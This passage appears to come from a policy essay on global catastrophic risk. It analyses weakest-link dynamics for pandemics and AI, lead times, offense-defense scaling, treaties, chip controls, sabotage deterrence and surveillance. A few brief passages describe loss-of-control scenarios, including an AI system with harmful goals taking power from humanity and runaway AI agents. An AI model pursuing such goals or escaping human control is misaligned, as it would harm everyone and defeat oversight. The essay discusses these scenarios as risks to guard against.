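|---|---|---|
| Equal | 85% | 70% |
| One fifth | 53% | 32% |
| One fiftieth | 10% | 18% |

Its share drops below half once it does less than about 18% as much work as each of the others.

Careless actors are often small because they lack money or skill, but they may grow. Precautions cost money, so an actor that skips them can do more work on the same budget. Strict rules can also shift work to actors that ignore them. If one of the nine careful actors closed down and the careless tenth took over its work, the total hazard would rise by more than 80%, even though the total amount of dangerous work would stay the same.

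### Defences that protect everyone

Suppose defences stop 90% of failures, whoever causes them. The table shows the world's risk over 20 years.

| | No defences | Defences stop 90% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Nine actors at 0.1%, one at 5% | 70.1% | 11.4% |
| All ten at 0.1% | 18.1% | 2.0% |

In this example, the defences reduce the risk more than reforming the tenth actor would. Defences that stopped 83% of failures would reduce the risk about as much as the reform.

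The tenth actor still accounts for 85% of the hazard after the defences are in place, so it dominates the risk as much as before. But reforming it then lowers the 20-year risk by only 9 percentage points, compared with 52 without defences. A government choosing between the two policies needs to know the size of the total risk as well as who causes most of it.

Defences may also work better against some actors than others. They may stop accidents more reliably than deliberate attacks, because a malicious actor can study them and look for a way around them. If the defences stopped 90% of the careful actors' failures but only half of the tenth actor's, the tenth actor's share would rise to 97% and the 20-year risk would be 41%.

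### The leaders' head start

Defences take time to build, and the companies that lead in AI may provide some of that time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) starts from the falling cost of training. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. As costs fall, more actors can afford what only the leaders had before, but the leaders can also buy better performance with the same money. The biggest spenders therefore usually reach new capabilities, including dangerous ones, before others do.

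The lead time is the period between the first actor reaching a dangerous capability and the least careful actor reaching it. During this period, governments can learn what is coming, and the leader can use its model to strengthen defences. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to make the leading companies test their models and share what they find.

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this interval an "adaptation buffer". She thinks it is unrealistic to keep a capability from criminals permanently when it gets cheaper every year. She compares this to a world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

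Suppose a careless actor acquires a dangerous capability four months after the leader and then has a 5% risk a year of causing a catastrophe with it. An effective defence takes a year to build. If work on the defence starts when the leader discovers the capability, the world is exposed for eight months, with a 3.4% chance of catastrophe. Another four months of lead time would halve that chance, as would finishing the defence four months sooner, or predicting the capability and starting work four months before anyone has it. Toner recommends both delaying the spread of dangerous capabilities and forecasting them better.

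One success is not enough if AI keeps improving. If a new dangerous capability appeared every year, with the same lead time and the same delay in building a defence, the world would be exposed to the latest one for eight months of each year.

### When the head start is too short

Open-weight models are now four to seven months behind closed models at cyber attacks. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that a shorter lag gives defenders less time to prepare. According to an article in Lawfare, the Chinese company DeepSeek roughly matched OpenAI's o1 model within months. That did little harm because o1's new ability was general reasoning, but the same speed would be alarming if the ability helped people make biological weapons.

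A leader that publishes a model's parameters, or lets a thief copy them, gives up its lead at once. The lead also shrinks when there is little left to improve. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more on that task gives almost no advantage. Pilz and colleagues note that the leaders could still run many more copies of a model than a small group, which would help them defend against equally capable rivals.

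Lead time also does little good if nobody outside the company knows about the danger. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out in *The Next Mythos Moments* (2026) that American officials abruptly restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026. A company that found dangerous biological abilities in its next model might hesitate to tell a government that could restrict that model too.

Toner limits her argument to misuse and doubts that the same strategy would work if companies lost control of AI systems more capable than people. One reason, given by Pilz and colleagues, is that a model its developer can't control is hard to use for defence. A careful company could recognise the problem and decide not to deploy the model, but as training became cheaper, somebody else could build one like it. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, adds that there may be a long delay between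 learning how to build powerful AI and learning how to make it safe. If that delay is longer than the lead time, the careless actor will be able to build powerful AI before there is a safe method to copy.

### Repairing software

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview is the best test of a head start so far. From April 2026, about 50 organisations in Project Glasswing used the model to repair their own systems. Finding flaws is a best-shot good, because one capable searcher can report a flaw on behalf of everyone who uses the software.

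Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software, and that the slow part was now checking the flaws, reporting them to the people responsible and repairing them. By that day, Anthropic had told 281 open-source projects about 1,596 flaws and knew of repairs to only 97 (about 6%), according to figures quoted by the computer security site Openwall (2026). In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join the project.

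These are Anthropic's own figures, and critics have questioned them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and objects that the company withholds the details needed to check its claims. The security company VulnCheck estimates that Anthropic had reported less than a tenth of its findings to the software's maintainers.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins are more positive. Companies such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks used Mythos to repair their own software before attackers could exploit the flaws, and they may have needed only a few weeks. Both accounts could be right, because large companies have security teams, while many open-source projects depend on volunteers. The low number of repairs in May shows that a head start in finding flaws helps much less without people to repair them, but it was an early count, so we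 can't tell from it how many flaws will remain when criminals get a similar model.

### Protection against pandemics

Pandemic defences take longer to build. The first COVID-19 vaccines came into general use in December 2020, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was very fast for a vaccine, but the disease had already spread around the world. Leicht and Phillips-Robins therefore argue that governments need to arrange disease surveillance and stockpile equipment before a dangerous AI model appears.

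A vaccine's design is a best-shot good because every country can use the best one, whoever invented it. Manufacturing is closer to a summation good, since the supply of doses is the total that all factories make. But a vaccine protects against a particular disease, and an attacker might design a pathogen to evade it. According to 80,000 Hours, this is why the biologist Kevin Esvelt and some other experts expect the best protection against man-made pandemics to come from physics and engineering.

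Reusable rubber respirators are one example. They typically filter out 99% of particles, cost less than $50 each, and can last more than ten years in storage. Researchers at Blueprint Biosecurity estimate that keeping enough for essential workers everywhere would cost about $50 billion over 20 years, or $2.5 billion a year. That is less than a tenth of what the United States alone spends on defence against biological threats. One rich country could pay for the whole stockpile, even if other governments contributed nothing and laboratories elsewhere were careless. The respirators could keep hospitals and food supplies running during a pandemic while scientists worked on treatments, but they would not end it.

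Early detection is partly a best-shot good too, because one laboratory that recognises a new pathogen can warn the whole world. Laboratories can sequence all the genetic material in a sewage sample, which might reveal a disease that spreads for years before anyone feels ill. If infections double every four days, a warning 12 days earlier comes when only an eighth as many people have caught the disease. But the laboratory needs samples from the right place, and an outbreak may start where nobody is collecting them.

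80,000 Hours also mentions ways to clean indoor air, including a form of ultraviolet light called far-UVC. Like respirators, they don't require anyone to identify the pathogen first, but they would have to be installed in a great many buildings.

### How attack and defence scale

AI can help both attackers and defenders, and it isn't obvious who gains more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, study what happens when both sides put in more effort. In their model of hacking, some software contains N undiscovered flaws. An attacker finds A of them, while defenders find D and repair them. If each side finds flaws at random, independently of the other, the expected number that only the attacker knows is

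A × (N − D) / N

provided that neither A nor D is larger than N. With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Flaws found by each side | 10 | 50 | 90 | 99 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number known only to the attacker | 9 | 25 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

At first, extra effort by both sides to find flaws mainly helps the attacker, because the two sides find different ones. Eventually the defenders find nearly all of them, leaving the attacker little to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in their model of a ground invasion. A small defending army leaves gaps along the border for the invader to break through, while a large enough one can cover the whole border.

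The table is less reassuring if a single unrepaired flaw could lead to a catastrophe. Even when each side finds 99 of the 100 flaws, the attacker can expect to find about one that the defenders missed. New software also brings new flaws, which the simple model leaves out.

Defenders do better if they and attackers tend to find the same flaws. VulnCheck found 18 cases in which somebody had repaired a flaw before Anthropic reported it, which is some evidence of overlap. But those 18 are a small share of the flaws Anthropic found, and nobody knows how closely attackers' discoveries would match defenders'.

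Defence doesn't always gain the advantage as both sides build more weapons. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the attacker to keep benefiting as both sides add missiles. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of destroying it. On average, 4% of the missiles get through, so the ship can expect one hit from 25 missiles and ten from 250. It could prevent this increase only by firing so many interceptors that they would get in each other's way.

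Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work. In their terms, defenders eventually win if they can fully protect every point an attacker might target. Vaccines for particular diseases seem unlikely to achieve this, because an attacker may be able to create new pathogens faster than defenders can create vaccines. Respirators and clean air come closer, since they work against any pathogen that spreads through the air, but people can't wear respirators all the time.

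Others suspect that attackers have the advantage in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that even an excellent model of proteins may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that biology already favours attackers and that AI may increase their advantage. If so, the same head start helps the leaders less against pandemics than against hacking.

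### Where defence depends on the least protected

Even when one actor invents a defence for everyone, the others still have to adopt it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which looks at organisations with outdated security, points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result helps defenders only if they invest. A hospital that never installs a security patch gains nothing from it, and may be in more danger because the patch can show attackers where the flaw is.

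The least protected organisation does not determine how much damage an attack can do when the attack must succeed against many organisations at once. Suppose 99 of 100 power companies install a security patch. An attacker who wants to cause a blackout anywhere can target the hundredth, so the weakest-link rule applies, but one who needs to shut down half of the companies at once will fail.

Something similar is true of pandemics. NTI's *The Role of Equitable Participation and Resource Distribution in Mitigating Biological Risks* (2024) argues that a more vulnerable community increases the risk to all the others. Think Global Health goes further, criticising governments that spend on protection at home while cutting funding for preparation abroad, and arguing that public safety can only be as strong as the world's weakest link.

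The least careful country does not fully determine everyone's risk when defences reduce the spread of disease. Suppose each infected person infects three others in an unprepared country, but only 0.6 others in a country with respirators and clean air. An infected traveller who arrives in the prepared country causes an average of 1.5 further infections before the outbreak dies out. In the unprepared country, the same traveller could start an epidemic. The prepared country would still suffer if thousands of infected people arrived, so it benefits from helping its neighbour. This kind of protection is called a weaker-link good, because a country's own precautions help it even when its neighbour is less careful.

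### Harm that stays local

The least careful actor also cannot endanger the world if its failures stay local. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk stayed local because anthrax does not readily spread from person to person. Whether a contagious disease spreads more widely depends partly on how well the country where it escapes can respond.

In one simple model, a single infected person starts an epidemic with probability

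1 − 1/R

where R is the average number of people each case infects. (The formula assumes that some people infect many others while most infect few or none, and it applies when R is above 1.) If R is 3, the chance is 67%. If masks and cleaner air reduce R to 1.5, the chance falls to 33%, and if they reduce it to 1 or less, the outbreak dies out. A moderate defence can therefore make a big difference to a laboratory's hazard if the pathogen is only moderately contagious.

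Containing the harm protects others and also gives the actor more incentive to take care. In the earlier example, a country gained from taking less care because it bore only a twentieth of the expected harm. If all the harm stayed within its borders, the country would bear all of it and have a strong reason to be careful.

Whether the harm from one AI deployment can be contained depends on what the system can do. BlueDot Impact describes two routes to disaster. In one, a single organisation deploys a highly capable AI system with harmful goals, which is enough to take power away from humanity for good. In the other, the systems are less capable, and the disaster happens only because many businesses deploy them. The least careful business may then make little difference, because no single deployment is enough. The outcome depends on whether so many businesses are careless that people can no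 longer recover.

### When every actor has the same flaw

Even careful actors can fail together if they all rely on the same faulty method. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the standard way of training AI has a hidden flaw, and that the flaw, if it exists, causes a catastrophe within 20 years no matter which developers are at work. The table shows the total risk when this shared risk is combined with the independent risks of the ten actors.

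| | Risk over 20 years |
|---|---|
| Nine actors at 0.1%, one at 5%, possible shared flaw | 76% |
| The tenth actor reformed, shared flaw still possible | 34% |
| The tenth actor reformed, shared flaw ruled out | 18% |

Reforming the tenth actor is still the best first step in this example. After that, the possible flaw accounts for 16 of the remaining 34 percentage points of risk, and no actor's existing precautions reduce that part. Inspectors who compared the ten developers would not notice the flaw, because all ten would look equally safe.

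Mirror bacteria were a shared blind spot in biology. The scientists working towards them were not careless by the standards of their field, which had not yet understood the danger. 80,000 Hours calls the discovery that mirror life could be so dangerous one of the biggest recent successes in biosecurity. Stricter rules for the least careful laboratory would have achieved little. The useful step was to find the danger and make it common knowledge, so that everyone knew about it and knew that others did too.

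Common knowledge of a flaw also helps in a race. A company that discovers the flaw privately may stop, but it will worry that a rival that doesn't know about it is going ahead. If both know about the flaw, and each knows that the other knows, each has more reason to expect the other to stop.

Publishing a software flaw can help even though criminals also read about it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) cites the legal scholar Peter Swire, who argues that flaws in open software are hard to keep secret and that publishing them prompts programmers to fix them. But an army doesn't publish the location of its land mines, because it has little to learn from outsiders. Publishing a way to make a virus more dangerous is more like publishing the location of land mines, since an attacker can use the information at once and defenders may need years to respond. Warnings about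 mirror life were safer to publish because nobody could yet make mirror bacteria.

Once a shared flaw is public, careful actors can correct it. An actor that ignores the flaw is then unusually dangerous, so the risk again depends on the least careful actor.

### The conditions for each danger

The table applies these conditions to the main routes to catastrophe. "Yes" means the condition holds, which supports the claim that the least careful actor dominates the risk or makes it much worse. Misuse of either pathogens or AI meets more of the conditions than accidents do, mainly because attackers can go where safeguards are weakest.

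| Condition | Research accidents with pathogens | Deliberate attacks with pathogens | Loss of control of AI | Misuse of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much of the dangerous activity goes through the least careful actor | Usually no: many laboratories share it | Yes, if attackers know which supplier is laxest | Not at first, but more likely as it catches up | Yes, if its model is capable enough |
| The harm spreads worldwide | Only if the pathogen is contagious enough | Only if the pathogen is contagious enough | Only if people cannot contain the system | Depends on the attack |
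| Defences leave most of the danger in place | Partly: respirators and early detection could help | More than for accidents: attackers can plan around defences | Unknown: nobody has shown how to contain very advanced AI | Partly: repairs work where people install them |
| The least careful actor catches up before defences are ready | Not relevant to pathogens that laboratories already hold | Likely, unless preparations start early | Likely, if safe methods take longer to develop than powerful AI | Likely for organisations that are slow to make repairs |
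| Its failures do not come from a flaw that all actors share | Mostly yes, but mirror bacteria were an exception | Yes | Doubtful: developers may rely on the same methods | Partly: many organisations use the same faulty software |

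## What can raise the standard of the least careful actor?

Raising the standard of the least careful supplier or developer would remove much of the danger of deliberate misuse. Whether help, payments or penalties are suitable depends on why an actor is careless. If an actor refuses every agreement or wants a catastrophe, the others may have to rely on control or force.

### Paying for those who lack means

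Smallpox killed between 300 and 500 million people in the twentieth century, according to Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*. It could disappear only if every country eliminated it, and some could not do so without help. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, puts the benefits of eradication at more than 400 times the costs, though the figure in his *Global Disease Eradication* was about 90. He argues that rich countries should, in theory, have been willing to pay, yet the campaign nearly failed for lack of money.

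Donors gave $98 million to eradicate smallpox, and the countries that still had the disease spent $200 million. The United States, the largest donor, recovers its contribution every 26 days through savings on vaccination and health care. But each rich country hoped that another would pay, and no strong lobby pressed governments to contribute.

A game from Arce and Sandler shows how this can happen even when a single donor would gain by contributing. Two countries can each contribute at a cost of 2. One contribution is worth 3 to each country, and two together are worth 4 to each. A country does better by contributing if the other doesn't (1 instead of 0) and by holding back if the other does (3 instead of 2). If each decides independently and contributes half the time, neither contributes in a quarter of cases, and each gains 1.5 on average. An institution that merely told them whose turn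 it was would raise the average to 2, and neither country would gain by disobeying.

How a campaign spends its money also matters. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, which draws lessons from smallpox for malaria, quotes D. A. Henderson, who led the smallpox campaign. He said the affected countries bore most of the cost but, with few exceptions, spent little more on controlling the disease than they had before. The campaign found many unproductive health workers and clinics, and a fairly small amount of outside help made them effective. Money and training might do the same for a laboratory whose staff want to be careful but don't know how.

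Polio eradication faces obstacles that money can't easily remove. Wild poliovirus remains endemic only in Afghanistan and Pakistan, which together had 52 cases in 2025 (Herriman, *Polio cases rise in Afghanistan*, 2026). Pakistan's count fell from 31 in 2025 to 12 by 4 December 2026 (Arab News, *Pakistan confirms 12th polio case of 2026 ahead of nationwide vaccination drive*, 2026). But Afghanistan had 42 cases by 23 October, twice its 2025 total (Xinhua, *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases*, 2026), so the two countries have already passed their combined 2025 total.

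Afghan officials blame the return of large numbers of refugees from Pakistan. In Pakistan, militants and some hard-line clerics have spread the false claim that the vaccine causes infertility, and security restrictions keep vaccinators away from some children in Bannu, one of the two worst-affected districts. IANS's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case in 2026 from Khyber Pakhtunkhwa* (2026) describes how gunmen kidnapped four polio workers on 2 November and killed two police officers the next day on their way to guard a vaccination team. Buying more vaccine doesn't help children whom vaccinators can't reach. The weakest link here is a few districts that the government does not fully control, and even a government that wants to vaccinate every child can struggle to reach them.

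### Paying those who gain from carelessness

In the earlier example of twenty countries, a country that cut care gained $1 billion overall and cost the other nineteen $1 billion each. The others could therefore pay it between $1 billion and $19 billion to be careful, and both sides would be better off. If they paid $2 billion, the careless country would gain $1 billion more than it would by cutting care, and the others would together save a net $17 billion.

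Someone still has to collect the money from the countries, because none would gain by paying alone. The price is at least $1 billion, and no country would save more than that. Each would prefer the others to pay. *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?* identifies a similar problem with eradicating diseases, where the wider economic benefits don't necessarily go to those who pay.

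Payment may also reward threats. Suppose the others pay the careless country $5 billion, and four more countries that had never planned to cut care then demand the same. Paying all five costs $25 billion but prevents only $19 billion of harm. Paying for specific safety measures reduces this problem. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has a fund that works this way. Since the early 1990s, it has covered developing countries' agreed extra costs of giving up those chemicals, such as the cost of converting a factory, so a country with no factory to convert can't claim that cost.

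Such a bargain is harder to strike over advanced AI. A government that expects AI to give it a lasting military advantage may want more than the others can offer, and it may not trust them to keep paying once it has fallen behind.

### Agreements on weakest-link goods

Payments can also keep countries in an agreement. *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2020) proves that identical countries don't need an agreement on a weakest-link good, as long as they settle on the best equilibrium by themselves. Countries that differ need one, but it fails without payments. The country that wants the least protection would have to supply more than it prefers, and it can lower the shared level again by leaving.

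The two owners on Hirshleifer's island who preferred dyke heights of 2 and 4 illustrate this. Suppose each owner's welfare is bx − x²/2, where x is the shared height of the dykes and b is the height he prefers.

| | Owner who prefers 2 | Owner who prefers 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both build to 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Both build to 3 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 9 |

A height of 3 is best for the two owners together, but the first would lose 0.5 by agreeing to it. The second would gain 1.5, so both benefit if he pays the first anything between 0.5 and 1.5. Caparrós and Finus find that differences between the parties can help cooperation when payments are possible. If the preferred heights were 1 and 5, an agreement to build to 3 would raise the total by 4 rather than 1, because the island would otherwise have a dyke of only 1.

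Free riding returns when several countries could pay. With a third owner who also prefers 4, the best height for the group is 3⅓. If all three agree on that height and the two who want more protection split the smallest payment the first owner will accept, each of the two ends up with 7.33. If one of the two stays out, the other still gains by paying for a height of 3, and the one who stayed out gets 7.5 without paying anything.

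### Trade restrictions and minimum participation

In addition to its payments, the Montreal Protocol barred members from trading in the controlled chemicals with non-members and, later, from importing some products that contained them. The treaty could take effect only after at least eleven parties, accounting for two thirds of world consumption of those chemicals, had ratified it.

A simple model shows how the two devices work together. It has the same twenty countries, and each one's trade with each of the others is worth $0.2 billion. A treaty requires members to take care, which costs each of them its $1 billion gain, and bans all trade between members and non-members. (The real ban was much narrower.) A country therefore loses its trade with non-members if it joins and its trade with members if it doesn't. The table shows its costs in billions of dollars.

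| Other countries that have joined | Cost of joining | Cost of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 13 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 19 | 1.0 | 3.8 |

The first few countries would lose by joining, but once thirteen have joined, every other country wants to follow. A minimum-participation clause gets the treaty past this threshold. If the treaty takes effect only when fourteen countries have ratified it, a country that ratifies early loses nothing while it waits. Once the fourteenth ratifies, the remaining six have a reason to join too.

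Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, but membership doesn't measure how much the treaty changed what countries did. Arce and Sandler argue that the protocol and two European agreements on air pollution mostly required what countries would have done anyway. One of the European agreements required its members to cut sulphur emissions by 30%, and on average they had made two thirds of that cut before it was drafted. The first countries to ratify the Montreal Protocol included the main producers and users of the chemicals, so its trade restrictions mattered most for countries that joined later.

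Trade restrictions would be harder to use for laboratory or AI safety. A customs officer can test a refrigerator for banned gases, but can learn little from a vaccine or an AI model about how carefully it was developed. Arce and Sandler also classify treaty enforcement as a weaker-link good, because smugglers go where enforcement is poorest. Setting the minimum participation for a safety treaty is difficult too. A treaty that takes effect without the most dangerous country leaves most of the risk in place, but requiring that country's ratification lets it block the treaty.

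### Controlling chips

An actor that refuses every agreement may still need something that only others can supply. For engineered pandemics, this might be synthetic DNA, which is why there are laws on screening orders for it. For advanced AI, it is mainly chips.

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad that they are not allowed to buy. Its main provision, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will give a company from China or another restricted country more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets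 Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will also need a licence. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that if a data centre refuses to identify its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use.

The limit still allows large training runs. At 40% of their maximum speed, 750 H100s would take about six months to perform 5 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly the amount that Epoch AI's estimates imply was used to train Kimi K2.5, the Chinese model that matched Grok 4. A company might also rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected data centres, because the limit applies to a single centre or a linked group. But it would fall behind a rival that could use a hundred times as much computing power, giving others more time to build defences.

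The rule may not last in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had earlier advised that its export rules did not cover renting out computing power, and had asked Congress for new powers. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, President Trump suggests that the United States could sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer Nvidia's best. China is also developing its own chips. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was ordering few of the H200s it could buy under licence, although he thought Chinese chips were probably many years behind.

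These controls restrict companies based on where they are headquartered, regardless of how careful they are. The rule does not restrict xAI or Mistral, for example, despite their failing grades for safety, and a Chinese company gets no more chips by improving its safety. If licences depended on inspections and safety standards, restricted companies would have a reason to become more careful. But licensing on that basis would conflict with the rule's other purpose of keeping the United States ahead.

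### Inspection

Inspections deter violations only if violators expect to lose more from getting caught than they gain from taking less care. In the earlier example, a fine of more than $1 billion would deter the careless country if it were certain to have to pay. If inspectors detect only one violation in five, the fine has to exceed $5 billion. If no country would agree to pay more than $2 billion, inspectors need to catch more than half of all violations.

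Large data centres are fairly easy to find because they use hundreds of megawatts of electricity. It is harder to know what runs inside them, and harder still to tell an illegal biological weapons laboratory from a vaccine laboratory. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspections would catch violators.

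### Threatening sabotage

States can also threaten to stop a dangerous project by force. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and current Meta chief AI officer Alexandr Wang develop this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They build on nuclear deterrence, in which each side refrains from attacking because the other could destroy it in return. If a state tried to dominate the world by building superintelligence, its rivals could disable the project. They might first spy on it, then use cyber attacks to spoil its training or cut off its power, and finally bomb its data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". It recommends that states make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections, so that a threat doesn't lead to war by mistake.

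In Tan's pessimistic model, competitors race because neither can stop the other. Sabotage would remove that assumption. It could also deter a state that doesn't care about the danger. Suppose such a state expects a project to cost 10 and to bring in 45 if rivals don't disable it. The project stops being worth starting once the chance of successful sabotage exceeds 78%.

However, rivals would have to notice the project in time and agree on when it had gone too far. AI improves gradually, so there may be no obvious point at which to act, whereas a nuclear strike is hard to mistake for anything else. Rivals might also sabotage a careful project because they feared losing the race, and a less careful one might then overtake it. Bombing another nuclear power's data centre could cause the kind of catastrophe the threat was supposed to prevent. Once thousands of people have downloaded an open-weight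 model, there is also no single data centre to attack.

Another danger is that one government could mistake an accident for an attack. The political scientist Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks how either government could assure the other that an intrusion by runaway AI agents was not deliberate. The question would be more urgent if both governments already expected sabotage.

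### The vulnerable world hypothesis

None of these methods would work if a catastrophe required nothing scarce and nothing that others could see. Bostrom (2019) considers this possibility in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. So far, humanity has drawn mostly white balls, which do good, and grey ones, which do some good and some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His best-known example is a home-made nuclear weapon.

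His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its semi-anarchic default condition. He defines this condition by three features:

- Governments cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global problems of cooperation or to stop states from doing great harm.
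- People's motives vary so widely that at least a few would cause a catastrophe, even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population. Individuals with home-made weapons could cause such an event, but so could states. If a new weapon gave an advantage to whoever struck first, for example, each government might attack because it feared that its rival would.

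Bostrom considers halting dangerous technology and changing people's motives, but doubts that either could protect the world in general. Governments would have to halt the right technology everywhere, and in the home-made weapon example, even a tiny number of people with the wrong motives could cause a catastrophe. That leaves preventive policing (stopping people before they act) and stronger global governance. Preventive policing would need that governance, because one country that didn't police its own people would leave everyone exposed.

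In Bostrom's most extreme example, everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officials decide whether to intervene. He argues that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives us a reason to develop the capacity for policing and governance, and that we have to weigh this reason against the dangers of doing so. He does not claim to have shown that the hypothesis is true, or that the world should build such a surveillance system now.

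Tyranny is the most obvious danger. A government with such a system could use it against its opponents, and a world government would have no outside rival to limit its power. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of a paper by Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi, gives the example of a world government that removes a 1% risk of extinction through biological weapons but locks in authoritarian control that makes the whole future 5% less valuable. On average, the future is then worth 95% of what a free and surviving civilisation would achieve, compared with 99% without the world government. On these figures, the government would be worth having only if it removed more than 5 percentage points of risk. Forethought adds that advanced AI could enforce such a government's rules indefinitely, so later generations might not be able to correct the mistake.

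Police working on this scale would also make errors. Suppose ten million people could make the weapon and one in a million would use it, so about ten people are dangerous. To keep the chance of a catastrophe at around 1%, the police need a 99.9% chance of stopping each of them. If they also wrongly flag one harmless person in a thousand, they accuse about 10,000 innocent people to find those ten. A global authority could make larger mistakes. If it imposed one safety method on every AI developer and that method had a hidden flaw, no developer would be using another method that might reveal it.

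The burdens would probably be unequal as well. Powerful states would write many of the rules and could forbid others to develop technologies they already had themselves. Countries that think a system is unfair have less reason to join it or report honestly, and in a weakest-link problem it can matter if even a few countries stay out.

The strength of these objections depends on how common dangerous capabilities become. Watching a few hundred DNA suppliers and a few dozen large data centres is much less intrusive than watching eight billion people. Better defences, such as clean indoor air, could also reduce the need for surveillance.

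### Whom current measures bind

The measures in place in December 2026 were much more modest than anything in Bostrom's paper. Most were either non-binding or applied only to those under a particular government's authority.

The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House expected the talks by November. According to Bessent, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed at their November meeting in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. China promised more cooperation on AI in its account, which NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As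 China Seeks To Contain Chip War* describes. An incident channel may prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it doesn't oblige either government to meet a safety standard. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

In the White House accord of 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The Associated Press called it an accord to "self-police", and nobody can enforce it in court. No Chinese or European developer signed it, and Trump opposes global regulation of AI.

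The European Union's AI Act is binding on any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The fine for breaking these rules can reach 3% of a company's worldwide yearly sales, or $1.2 billion for a company with sales of $40 billion. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, until December 2027 at the earliest.

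California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. That would do little to deter a developer that stood to gain $1 billion by taking less care, though the publicity might cost it more than the fine.

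These laws identify the most capable models partly by how much computing went into training them. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in its strictest class, and California's threshold is 10²⁶. On Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5 falls below both. The European Commission can add a model below the threshold to the class, but as training becomes more efficient, a fixed threshold will miss more models that are as capable as the previous year's leading ones. Some of their developers may be much less careful than the developers of those earlier models were.

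The WHO Pandemic Agreement will be legally binding but is not yet in force. The World Health Assembly adopted it on 20 May 2025 without an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them. Under the planned sharing system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce in a pandemic, and would donate at least half of that share.

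Unequal burdens are central to this dispute. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, recalls in TARDE's *OMS alerta para urgência de tratado global sobre pandemias* that many countries had to wait for COVID-19 vaccines while others secured more doses than they needed. A country that expects to wait again has less reason to share a new virus quickly. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September negotiators still disagreed about which pathogens the annex should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part.

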